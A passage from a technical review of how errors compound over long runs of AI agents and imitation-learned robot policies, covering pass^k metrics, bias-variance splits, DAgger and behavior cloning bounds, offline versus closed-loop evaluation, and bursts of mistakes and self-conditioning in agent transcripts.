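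pass^2 = (average success rate)² + variance of the success rate across tasks

The gap between pass^2 and the square of the single-run rate therefore measures how much success rates differ between tasks. With more than two runs per task, researchers estimate pass^2 as the share of pairs in which both runs succeed. If an agent solves a task in three of four runs, both runs succeed in three of the six possible pairs, which gives 50%.

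The gap between the two agents grows with k. Pass^8 is 0.4% for the first and still 50% for the second. Real agents fall in between. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) cites results from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, on which GPT-4o had a single-run success rate of 60% and a pass^8 of 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 1.7% if all the tasks had been equally hard for it, and 60% if it had always solved some tasks and never solved the others.

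In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous. The comparison figure of about 60% comes from a statistical model in which a system's chance of success depends only on how long the task takes people, and all runs are independent. The model therefore assumes that tasks of the same length are equally hard for a given system.

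Differences in difficulty alone can make repeated runs of a task agree often. Suppose two tasks each take people an hour, and an agent has a 95% chance of success on one and a 5% chance on the other. Four independent runs of either task will all agree about 81% of the time. Someone who knew only the average chance of 50% would expect them to agree 12.5% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian's preferred model gives each task its own difficulty, but still allows for extra correlation between one system's runs on one task, because a system may be unusually good or bad at that task.

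How much repeated runs agree varies a lot between tests. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, on 32 coding scenarios. The model passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The testers picked this model because they expected its results to vary. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, agreement depended on the model even within one expense-reimbursement task. Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs, while Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

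In Mehta's own experiment, four models each answered 200 questions ten times, searching and reading documents over several steps. A majority vote among three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Mehta attributes the small gain to early wrong actions that commit the agent to a wrong path and recur across runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61% of the errors came from questions on which the runs took nearly the same actions and the majority was wrong, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. But among hard questions with consistent runs, about 30% of the answers marked wrong were correct but worded differently from the answer key, such as "Kelly Osbourne" for "Kelly Lee Osbourne".

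Repeated failure on a task shows that the failure is tied to the task, but it doesn't establish a constant bias within a run, because independent slips can also produce it. An agent with a 5% chance of a fatal slip at each of 100 steps completes the task 0.6% of the time, so four runs will all fail about 98% of the time, each at a different step. An agent may also do everything right until it reaches a step it can never perform, which makes the failure state-dependent. Conversely, a constant bias can produce a mix of successes and failures if it brings every run close to the limit of what the task tolerates, so that the outcome depends on chance. To identify a constant bias, researchers need to compare the direction of the errors from step to step on more than one task.

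### Bias and variance on long tasks

Hägele and colleagues provide the main evidence against the view on long tasks. They ran the same tasks many times, usually at least 30 times each, and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the correct one, and variance is the spread of the individual results around that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if the errors cancel out on average.

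They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, so the models are now several generations old. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. On SWE-bench, each run produced a list of unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) that passed or failed. If a test passes in a fraction q of the runs, the split is

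error = 1 − q, bias² = (1 − q)², variance = q(1 − q)

The share of variance for a single test is therefore q. If a test fails in every run, all of its error is bias, while if it passes in eight runs out of ten, 80% of its error is variance. A high share over many tests means that most failures occur on tests that the agent passes in other runs.

The toy loop shows what to expect if failures come from a constant bias. Suppose a = 1, the offset is 0.1 per step, and the random shocks are independent with a standard deviation of 1. After T steps, the squared bias is 0.01·T² and the variance is T. Variance's share of the mean squared error falls from 91% after 10 steps to 50% after 100 and 9% after 1,000, because a constant offset accumulates faster than random shocks.

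Hägele and colleagues found instead that the share of error due to variance rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions, in all of their main settings. They call this "our most robust finding" in their summary of the work. Longer tasks are usually harder, so they also compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning or actions than the median for that question had a higher share of error due to variance than shorter runs, although both groups were about equally accurate.

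The unanimous runs in METR's data are compatible with this result, although they seem to contradict it. Nguyen and Fithian's 83% figure combines short and long tasks and includes sets in which every run succeeded. It is also based on whole-task scores, whereas two runs that both fail a SWE-bench task can pass different unit tests.

In a further experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Each network then ran in a closed loop, working from its own previous output. The share of error due to variance rose as the runs went on, and larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. However, the networks always chose their most likely output, so the spread came from different starting points and not from chance. Measured variance can therefore be a dependence on the state.

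Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to science questions. This reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts.

The split compares separate runs, which is its most important limitation for studying time patterns. Suppose an agent drifts by +0.1 at every step in half of its runs and by −0.1 in the other half. Each run has a constant bias, but the average deviation is zero, so the split counts all of the error as variance. One of the researchers acknowledged the distinction in a reply to a critique on the forum LessWrong, writing that they had studied "cross-sample error-consistency" and not whether errors within a single transcript are correlated. The results are therefore evidence against a bias that is the same in every run, but not against one that arises early in a run and lasts until its end.

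In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the paper's measure of incoherence is a proportion, so a model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance counts as highly incoherent even though it almost never fails. RobertM also argues that the results on model size were mixed and don't support conclusions about far more capable systems, but accepts that the paper could have honestly reported that incoherence rises with task length.

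Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more technical problem with the multiple-choice tests. If a model's most common answer is correct, the measure counts all of its errors as variance, however rare they are. A model that is right eight times out of nine scores 1.0, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. The variance share can therefore rise just because a model becomes more accurate. Graham and colleagues also applied four other measures of inconsistency to the same data, and all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three model families.

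This undermines the claim that larger models can be more incoherent, but it doesn't explain the finding about length. Models were less accurate on questions that took longer reasoning. The artifact would therefore tend to lower the share of variance on those questions, but the share rose instead.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of length. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one can. The extra spread in answers would then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models. Comparing runs of the same question doesn't rule this out.

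Even if the spread comes from the models, it may not consist of isolated accidents. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that much of it arises when an agent loses track of information from early in its context. Such a failure would depend on what the context contains and how long it is. The post presents no data, but it proposes repeating the lost information just before the decision to see whether the error disappears.

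## The view that failures depend on the state

A third working assumption is that most failures depend on the state the system is in. The system works well in the states that its tests and training data covered but badly in some others, and its own actions help determine which states it reaches. For example, an agent may lose track of information only when its context grows long. Similarly, a delivery robot that can't climb out of a gutter works well on every sidewalk until it steers too close to the curb.

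If failures depend on the system's state, that would explain why brief faults caused hazards in only 68 of 7,200 simulated driving scenes, and why agents often either pass a given task every time or fail it every time. An average error rate then holds only while the system enters failure-prone states as often as it did when the rate was measured. To predict failures, engineers have to find out which states are failure-prone and how often the system enters them.

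Every failure happens in some state, so it is easy to say afterward that the failure depended on that state. The view helps predict failures only if they recur in the same states more often than expected by chance, or if someone can identify the condition that triggers them and show that they stop without it.

### A threshold in the toy loop

In the equation x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t), suppose a is 0.9 while the deviation x is below 0.5, but 1.1 once x reaches 0.5. A robot arm might behave this way if its camera loses sight of the object when the arm strays too far.

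A one-step shock of 0.4 dies out, shrinking to 0.05 after 20 steps. A shock of 0.6 grows by 10% at every step and reaches about 4 after 20 steps. The second shock is 1.5 times as large as the first, but its effect after 20 steps is more than 80 times as large.

With a = 0.9 everywhere, a constant offset of 0.1 made the deviation settle at 1.0. Here the same offset makes the deviation grow without settling. It reaches 0.47 after six steps and crosses the threshold at step 7, after which the loop amplifies it to 4.3 by step 20. With an offset of 0.04, the deviation settles at 0.4, below the threshold.

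The patterns also interact. If a shock of 0.15 arrives once the offset of 0.04 has brought the deviation to 0.4, the deviation jumps to 0.55 and then grows without limit. Neither would have caused this alone. The failure cannot be classified simply as an accident or a bias, because removing the shock, removing the offset or repairing the loop above 0.5 would each have prevented it. Effects also no longer simply add up. Two shocks of 0.3 in consecutive steps push the deviation to 0.57, past the threshold, but if the same shocks come ten steps apart, the deviation reaches only 0.40 and dies out.

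An engineer who tested this loop only with small shocks would measure a = 0.9 accurately and conclude that the loop was stable. Training data can also lack large shocks.

### Errors outside the expert's states

In imitation learning, a system learns to act from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. A good driver rarely leaves the lane, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of how to get back into it.

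Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Suppose that a task has T steps, that each wrong step costs 1, and that the policy errs with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits. The chance that its first error comes at any particular step is then at most about ε. After that error, the policy may be in a state that no demonstration covers. Its measured accuracy is no guide to such states, so in the worst case it is wrong at every remaining step. A first error at step 1 can therefore cost T, a first error at step 2 can cost T − 1, and so on. The expected cost is at most about

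ε·T + ε·(T − 1) + … + ε·1 = ε·T(T + 1)/2

The worst-case average number of wrong steps per run grows with the square of the task's length. Ross and Bagnell's bound, T²ε, is of the same order. With an error rate ε of 0.1% per step and 100 steps, the worst case is about five wrong steps per run, whereas independent slips would give an average of 0.1. Over 200 steps, the worst case rises to about 19.

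Some problems reach this rate of growth, but the bound assumes that the policy never recovers from a mistake. The rate also depends on how the policy learns. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. The analysis assumes a deterministic expert whose policy the learner can represent, and a learner that uses one policy for all steps. For a given number of demonstrations, the learner's shortfall in reward relative to the expert then grows only in proportion to T. If the total reward for the task has a fixed cap, the shortfall doesn't grow with T. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not increase with the length of the task.

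The quadratic growth in the bound is therefore possible but not inevitable. Foster and colleagues still expect behavior cloning to be unstable in practice, and consider the usual theoretical assumptions too coarse to explain when instability occurs.

### Training on the learner's own states

A direct remedy is to collect training data in the states that the learner reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with behavior cloning on the expert's demonstrations. The trained policy then performs the task, and the expert supplies the correct action for each state the policy visits. DAgger adds these examples to the data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the process. The data thus come to include states that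 the policy reaches through its own mistakes.

Let ε now be the error rate on the states that the policy itself reaches, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The expected extra cost is then at most

u·T·ε

If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the total loss grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the loss can again grow quadratically. DAgger therefore helps most where recovery is possible. It also needs an expert who can label new states and a policy that can do well across a wider range of them.

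Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the track floats in space. Training on more laps from a human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly alike and contained little about recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the behavior-cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the demonstrations never showed how to get free. DAgger's policies also ran into obstacles, but the expert labeled those states, and the policies learned to get past them.

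DAgger helped much less in reading handwritten words letter by letter, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that task, the policy's last output is only a small part of its next input, so its mistakes change the state much less.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The bounds in Ross and Bagnell and in Foster et al. rely on a policy that matches the expert's action exactly on most steps. A policy can do this when it chooses a chess move or a word, but it can't match a steering angle exactly, so it makes a small error at every step. The result then depends on whether the loop shrinks or amplifies these errors.

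Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that amplification can occur even in systems that look safe. In their main example, the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, both without control and under the expert's control. They considered learners whose policy is a smooth function of the current state, with at most some random noise that is the same in every state. For any such learner, some version of the problem has an error in operation that exceeds the best achievable error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows over T steps at least as fast as 1.05^T (about 130 for 100 steps), until it reaches a ceiling.

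A simplified example with one variable shows the mechanism. Suppose that the learner knows the system follows one of these two equations, but not which:

x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + u(t) or x(t+1) = −1.1·x(t) + u(t)

Here u(t) is the control action. The expert knows the right equation and keeps x at zero, so the demonstrations look the same in both cases. If the learner responds to a deviation with u = k·x, the loop multiplies the deviation by k + 1.1 in one system and by k − 1.1 in the other. Choosing k = −1.1 removes the deviation in one step in the first system, but multiplies it by −2.2 in the second. For any k, at least one factor has an absolute value of 1.1 or more, so a small error grows in at least one of the systems, in states that the demonstrations never included.

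The full proof uses systems in two or more dimensions that would be stable if the learner did nothing, but a learner that did nothing would fail to imitate the expert in the states that the demonstrations cover. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on such a system, the policies performed worse in operation as training went on, even though their error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions eventually did better than all the learned policies.

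If the system is unstable without control, the factor can grow as fast as 2^T, which exceeds 1,000 after ten steps. No algorithm that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can avoid this growth in every case. The exponential growth disappears if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, showed that two common practices in robotics can prevent this growth in errors. In action chunking, the policy commits to a short sequence of actions without checking the state in between, so its errors can't feed back during the sequence. Action chunking is enough if the system is stable when left alone. For other systems, the expert can add random noise to the actions during demonstrations, so that the recordings contain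 small deviations and the expert's corrections. Unlike DAgger, this doesn't require the expert to label new states afterwards.

### The gap between offline and closed-loop scores

Offline scores are computed on recorded states and can differ greatly from closed-loop results. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites a comparison of six versions of a Google robot policy, in which the correlation with real-world success was only 0.31 for offline accuracy but 0.92 for success in a closed-loop simulation.

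Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, traced much of such a gap to a single state, the robot arm's resting position. Four kinds of policy learned to pick up a ball with a low-cost arm and drop it in a basket. Cowling compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with the results of 930 attempts on the real arm. The policy with the lowest error, a diffusion policy, succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts, and in 96% of its attempts the arm never left the resting position.

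The demonstrations began with a short pause before the human operator moved. The correct prediction in those frames is to hold still, so a policy scored well on them in the offline test by doing nothing. On the robot, holding still leaves the next camera image almost unchanged, so the policy holds still again. No demonstration contains this failure, because the operator always moved eventually. When Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70.

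Another policy, SmolVLA, failed to start in 47% of its attempts. In attempts where the arm moved, SmolVLA's offline error predicted success well, with a rank correlation of −0.81 across 20 trained versions. With 200 training demonstrations, SmolVLA and the policy π0.5 had nearly the same offline error. SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of the attempts it started and π0.5 in 73%, but over all attempts SmolVLA succeeded in 38% and π0.5 in 73%. The offline score was therefore a reasonable guide to the states it covered, but it did not cover the resting position.

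Part of the starting problem came from the lighting, which was dimmer in the tests than in the demonstrations. In brighter light, the same diffusion policies started in 16 of 50 attempts instead of 2. The offline errors of different policies covered different numbers of future steps, so most comparisons between them are unreliable. The 71% and 73% come from the one pair that Cowling could compare directly.

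A better offline measure might close the gap, but Abbas, Jain and colleagues had little success finding one in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026). They tested 281 policies in about 1,700 trials in which a five-fingered robot hand had to grasp a network cable and plug it in. Only five of 67 offline measures reliably tracked success at plugging in, and only within one family of policies. All five measured how smooth and direct the predicted movement was, and their results were so similar that they amounted to one measure. None tracked success at grasping. Abbas and colleagues suggest that grasps fail at first contact, which replayed observations can't reproduce.

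Offline scores are still useful for comparing policies that differ widely. *WorldToken* (2026) compares 50 policies in a simulated kitchen and finds that lower offline error generally goes with higher closed-loop success, but offline error doesn't reliably rank policies with similar scores.

Agents that operate phone apps show a related effect. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) scores individual steps on recorded data, but gives the agent context closer to what it would have in live use. Across six models, this score tracked success in a live test better than the ordinary offline score did. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) points out a further limit of recordings for robots that work with people. A recording fixes the person's goals and reactions in advance, whereas a real person would adapt to what the robot does.

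### A compressed robot policy

The 8-layer robot policy that matched its 12-layer original offline and then failed all 72 closed-loop attempts is one of the few cases in which someone has tested rival explanations for the gap. Jia recorded how far each policy got in 24 of the attempts, and did the same for two versions with extra training:

| Policy | Moved the object | Grasped it | Kept hold of it | Brought it to the target |
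|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Compressed | 18 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Compressed, more training on the same data | 19 | 16 | 13 | 0 |
| Compressed, more training with added task-related data | 20 | 12 | 10 | 0 |

The original policy delivered 15 of the 19 objects it held. At that rate, the compressed policy would have delivered eight or nine of the 11 it held. Its skill had declined moderately in the early stages and disappeared in the last one.

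Jia tested whether a constant bias caused the compressed policy's failures. From four starting positions where both policies failed, the compressed policy commanded on average 6.7 mm less upward movement per step than the original, and 10.3 mm less in the last third of the run. Jia therefore added a fixed upward correction to every command, trying six sizes from 2 to 20 mm with 36 attempts each. The compressed policy succeeded at most once at each size. The corrections were large enough to affect performance, since adding 6 mm to the original policy's commands cut its successes from 19 in 36 attempts to 3.

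Jia then put a lower limit on the vertical commands from the moment the policy first commanded the gripper to close, which prevented the net downward movement. The policy still grasped the object in 16 or 17 of 36 attempts, but delivered it in at most two, no more than without the limit. The weak lift was therefore a symptom of a wider problem.

More training on the original data didn't help. The policy had no successes in 24 attempts after 5,000 further steps, and none in 36 after 10,000 steps in a separate run. Adding recordings of real robots from the task's domain brought its average gripper and rotation commands closer to the original's, but it still had no successes. Average behavior can evidently improve while behavior in the states that matter stays wrong.

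Jia repaired the policy with data from the simulator in which it had to operate. Jia recorded 324 successful runs by the original policy there and drew half of each training batch from them. After choosing a version of the repaired policy on one set of object layouts, Jia tested it on layouts that were not in the recordings. It succeeded in 18 of 36 attempts, compared with 17 for the original, so eight layers were enough for the task. A control policy given the same amount of training without the new recordings never succeeded more than once in 36 attempts.

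These results fit a state-dependent deficiency much better than a constant bias, but they don't establish what causes the deficiency. They come from one task, one simulator and one family of models. The new recordings also differed from the old data in several ways at once: they showed states from the simulator, contained only successful runs, used the original policy's actions as the correct answers, and had the simulator's visual style. Jia didn't test these features separately.

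The repair also differed from DAgger because it used recorded states that the original policy had reached, not states that the compressed policy had reached. It is therefore not direct evidence that the compressed policy lacked training on the consequences of its own mistakes. Jia favors that explanation but calls it an interpretation.

### States that defeat many systems

If failures depend on the state, different systems may fail in the same states. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested this in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, using a fixed set of decision points from household simulations, text games, customer service, web browsing and coding. At each point, each system chose the agent's next action from a list and separately answered factual questions about the situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was carrying. Most of the systems were "System One"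 models, which score the options in a single pass without writing out any reasoning.

Li and colleagues focused on errors in which a system answered every factual question correctly but chose the wrong action. The 14 fast systems that chose correctly more than half of the time made 53,382 such errors. To see how often these errors would coincide by chance, they shuffled each system's errors among states in the same category. In the actual data, 56% of the errors fell on states where at least seven of the 14 systems failed in this way, compared with 16% after shuffling. All 14 systems failed in this way on 141 states, while none would be expected by chance.

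The contrast is weaker for states in which fewer systems failed. States in which at least three systems failed accounted for 85% of the errors, compared with 78% expected by chance. Still, each system chose correctly in 74% to 94% of the states in which no other system failed, but in only 1% to 16% of the states in which all 13 others failed.

Some of this agreement may arise because six of the 14 systems are Qwen3.8-27B or adaptations of it, and so may share its weaknesses. Errors in the answer key would also make every system appear to fail in the same states. In the simulated environments, 5% to 42% of the choices marked wrong, depending on the system, were as good as the listed answer. However, GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers, chose correctly in 40% of the 141 states, compared with 88% of all states. This suggests that many of the 141 have a valid answer that the faster systems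 missed.

The study also tests only half of the view, because the decision points in its simulations came from scripted runs rather than from runs by the systems under test. The results show that errors cluster in particular states, but not that a system's own actions lead it into those states.

To find out what makes a state hard, Li and colleagues generated 1,200 states in which four facts and an ordered list of rules determined the right action. JEV, a commercial System One model, answered questions about the facts almost perfectly. It chose the right action every time when given only the facts, but 79% of the time when it had to work from the record of the agent's earlier steps. Adding a summary of the relevant facts to the record raised its accuracy to 97%, while adding irrelevant facts in the same form lowered it to 75%.

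This resembles the reminder test proposed for agents that lose track of early information. JEV still had the facts, since it could report them when asked, but it often failed to combine them when they were scattered through a long record. Not every model has this weakness, since Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight language model, chose correctly in 99% of the same states from the record alone.

The remedy helped much less at the original decision points. Supplying the correct answers to the factual questions raised accuracy by at most about seven percentage points for all but two of the fast systems. In the household simulation, giving JEV the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or going to an appliance, raised its accuracy by 16 points, about three times as much as any set of facts did.

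## Whether one mistake makes the next more likely

The isolated-accident view implies that a mistake does not change the chance of the next one. If failures depend on the state, a mistake can raise that chance, for example by leaving a false statement in the agent's context or a wrong file on disk.

The two views therefore predict different spacing between mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its steps wrong. If mistakes are independent, the step after a mistake is also wrong 5% of the time, so most mistakes stand alone, and three given steps in a row are all wrong only once in 8,000 times. If mistakes lead to further mistakes, they come in bursts separated by long correct stretches. Catching the first mistake of a burst would prevent several others.

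### Step-by-step labels from agent runs

Rahman and colleagues looked at this spacing directly in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Their 2,518 runs consisted of 1,851 computer-use tasks in a terminal, 565 software repairs and 102 analyses of biological data. They counted a step as a mistake only if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task.

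Two annotators independently marked the first mistake in each run. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on the step where it first occurred. These figures cover only first mistakes. For the other steps in the software and computer-use runs, Rahman and colleagues checked and standardized labels from two existing datasets. The science runs have no such labels, so the rates below exclude those runs.

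In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one.

The labeling method may exaggerate this clustering. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) labeled one of the two source datasets by starting from the test that a failed run didn't pass and tracing the error back to the earliest decision behind it. This procedure finds chains of mistakes but can miss a slip that had no consequences. They also favored runs with clear failure cascades when assembling their benchmark. If many of those runs entered the later study, its sample contains more bursts than ordinary use would produce.

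A language model then classified each of the 6,967 mistakes as a root error or a cascade error (a consequence of another mistake), and a second model repeated the classification as a check (kappa 0.64). Root errors made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run, 46% in the middle third and 39% in the last. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, were the most common mistakes, but only 35% of them were root errors, compared with 69% of reasoning errors.

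The total number of mistakes rises from each third of a run to the next, so the falling share of root errors doesn't mean that agents make fewer of them late in a run. If the number of root errors stayed constant, a rise of about half in the total would lower their share from 58% to 39%. A late mistake also has more earlier mistakes that a judge could attribute it to, which alone may lower the late share.

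Rahman and colleagues found that 30.5% of runs with a first mistake recovered, meaning that they still solved the task. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. Within each of these domains, the recovery rates of agents that noticed the mistake and agents that didn't differed by no more than two percentage points. The researchers attribute the gap between the domains to feedback. In software engineering, tests reveal errors and confirm repairs, while terminal tasks often have no such check. The tasks also differ between the domains, and the study's comparisons between them are provisional.

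In about 43% of failed runs, annotators could not identify a first mistake. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually over several weak decisions. Neither bursts nor isolated slips explain them well. Such runs could result from a bias at every step that is too small for an annotator to mark, or from mistakes that the annotators overlooked.

### The rates as a two-state chain

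The rates define a simple model in which each step is either correct or wrong, and the chance of a wrong step depends only on the step before. Let p be the chance of a wrong step after a correct one, and r the chance after a wrong one. In the long run, the share s of wrong steps must satisfy

s = s·r + (1 − s)·p, which gives s = p/(1 − r + p)

A burst of wrong steps ends with probability 1 − r at each step, so it lasts 1/(1 − r) steps on average. Stretches of correct steps last 1/p steps on average.

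| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after a correct step (p) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong after a wrong step (r) | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Long-run share of wrong steps | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Mean length of a burst | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Mean burst with independent errors at the same share | 1.05 steps | 1.13 steps |
| Mean length of a correct stretch | 33 steps | 19 steps |

In the labeled runs, 4.3% and 10.9% of steps were actually wrong, close to the chain's values. This agreement checks the arithmetic more than the model, because both sets of figures come from the same labels.

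In the chain, a mistake's effect on later steps fades fast. Each step multiplies the extra risk of error by r − p, which is 0.37 in software engineering and 0.53 in computer use, so the extra risk decays like a single shock in the toy loop with *a* well below 1. After a wrong step in computer use, the chance of error is 58% at the next step, 36% at the one after and 15% at the fifth, close to the long-run rate of 11%.

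Mistakes seem to have longer-lasting effects in the real runs than in the chain. For a 30-step computer-use run, the chain implies that 48% of wrong steps in the first third directly follow a correct step, falling to 42% in each of the other two thirds. In the real runs, the share of root errors, a rough counterpart, kept falling from the middle third to the last. More importantly, a burst lasts only about two steps, yet most runs with a mistake went on to fail, and about 84% of failed runs ended on a step labeled correct. An agent can return to sensible steps without repairing its mistake, as when one renamed its account "Alex Turner" and then waited for a reply.

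When mistakes come in bursts, more runs also contain no mistakes at all. Over 30 steps of computer use, the chain gives a 20% chance of making no mistake, compared with 3% if errors were independent and had the same average rate.

### Harder runs as a rival explanation

Clustering alone doesn't show that one mistake causes the next. If some runs are harder than others from beginning to end, most mistakes will fall in the hard runs, and one wrong step will often follow another even if the first doesn't cause the second.

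Differences in difficulty between runs can reproduce exactly the two error rates that Rahman and colleagues measured, even if no mistake influences another. Suppose that 19% of computer-use runs are hard, with an independent 58.1% chance of error at each step, and that the rest are easy, with no chance of error. Every wrong step then belongs to a hard run, so the next step is wrong 58.1% of the time. Most correct steps belong to easy runs, so the step after a correct one is wrong 5.3% of the time.

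Their data contain signs that runs do differ in this way. Annotators marked no mistake in 1,022 of the 1,851 computer-use runs (55%), whereas the chain predicts about 20% for a run of average length. Some runs were much shorter than average, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it.

The extreme version of the explanation also fails. If a hard run had a 58.1% chance of error at every step, its first mistake would come within two steps on average. In the failed runs of the study's published benchmark, the median first mistake came about seven steps into a computer-use run and 14 steps into a software run. One would expect a correct stretch followed by a burst of mistakes if the first mistake changed something, but also if the task became hard partway through, for instance when the agent reached a program it didn't know how to use.

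The same ambiguity affects studies of repeated attempts. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) models an agent that retries a task with its failed attempt still in its context. In data from SWE-bench Verified, at least one of three attempts succeeded 81.2% of the time, compared with the 98.6% predicted if attempts were independent. The model fits the actual rate if errors at each step are 7.1 times as likely after a failed attempt. But the rate would also fall below the prediction if the agent could never solve some of the tasks, even if one attempt had no effect on the next.

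Researchers can separate the two explanations by planting mistakes. They give the same model the same task and change only whether the earlier answers in its context are right. The difficulty stays the same, so any difference in later accuracy must come from the planted mistakes.

### Planted mistakes and self-conditioning

Sinha, Arun and colleagues ran such an experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, added its number to a running total and reported the total. The task required no planning, and all but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

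The scoring separates new mistakes from those carried over from earlier turns. A turn counts as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. An uncorrected mistake at turn 10 therefore doesn't make turns 11 to 100 count as wrong.

Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, many models were less accurate than at the start, which shows the effect of a long context alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to err when its context contains its own earlier errors.

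Larger models handled length better. Given a correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy also declined as more errors were planted in the history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because training rewards language models for predicting the likely continuation of a text, and after a long record of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation.

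Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. In thinking mode, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get the answer right rather than to continue the text. They may also have been less exposed to the errors because their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not remove the effect. The strongest current agents reason before they act, so this pure form of self-conditioning may matter less for them than for the models of 2025.

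Hiding old turns from Gemma3 12B also helped, and showing it fewer recent turns gave higher accuracy over longer runs. The running-total task suits this remedy because the model needs only the last total and the dictionary. An agent repairing software can't discard its history so freely. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals was less successful. It helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and Qwen3's thinking models made new arithmetic errors while checking.

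Voting among sampled answers brought only a marginal gain, even with as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning would have used. Voting works best when errors are independent, but all the answers sampled at one turn share the same history, so a history full of errors plausibly makes many of them wrong at once.

The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated agent failures and judged that about 20% on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form) resembled self-conditioning. Nobody planted the mistakes in these runs, so the objection about harder runs applies here too.

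Wrong answers placed in a model's context can mislead it even on questions it would otherwise answer well. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares accuracy on the same spatial-reasoning problems with and without such answers, using 50 attempts per problem. With two wrong answers in the context, the rank correlation between the two accuracies was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For GPT-4.1 in particular, accuracy on a problem without the wrong answers was a poor guide to accuracy with them. This is hard to explain if they affected only problems that were already difficult.

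### A wrong value that persists without new slips

An error can also produce a long series of wrong answers without making a new slip more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, a 400-step ledger task. At each step, the model received a record and had to write, among other things, how many records it had processed so far. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

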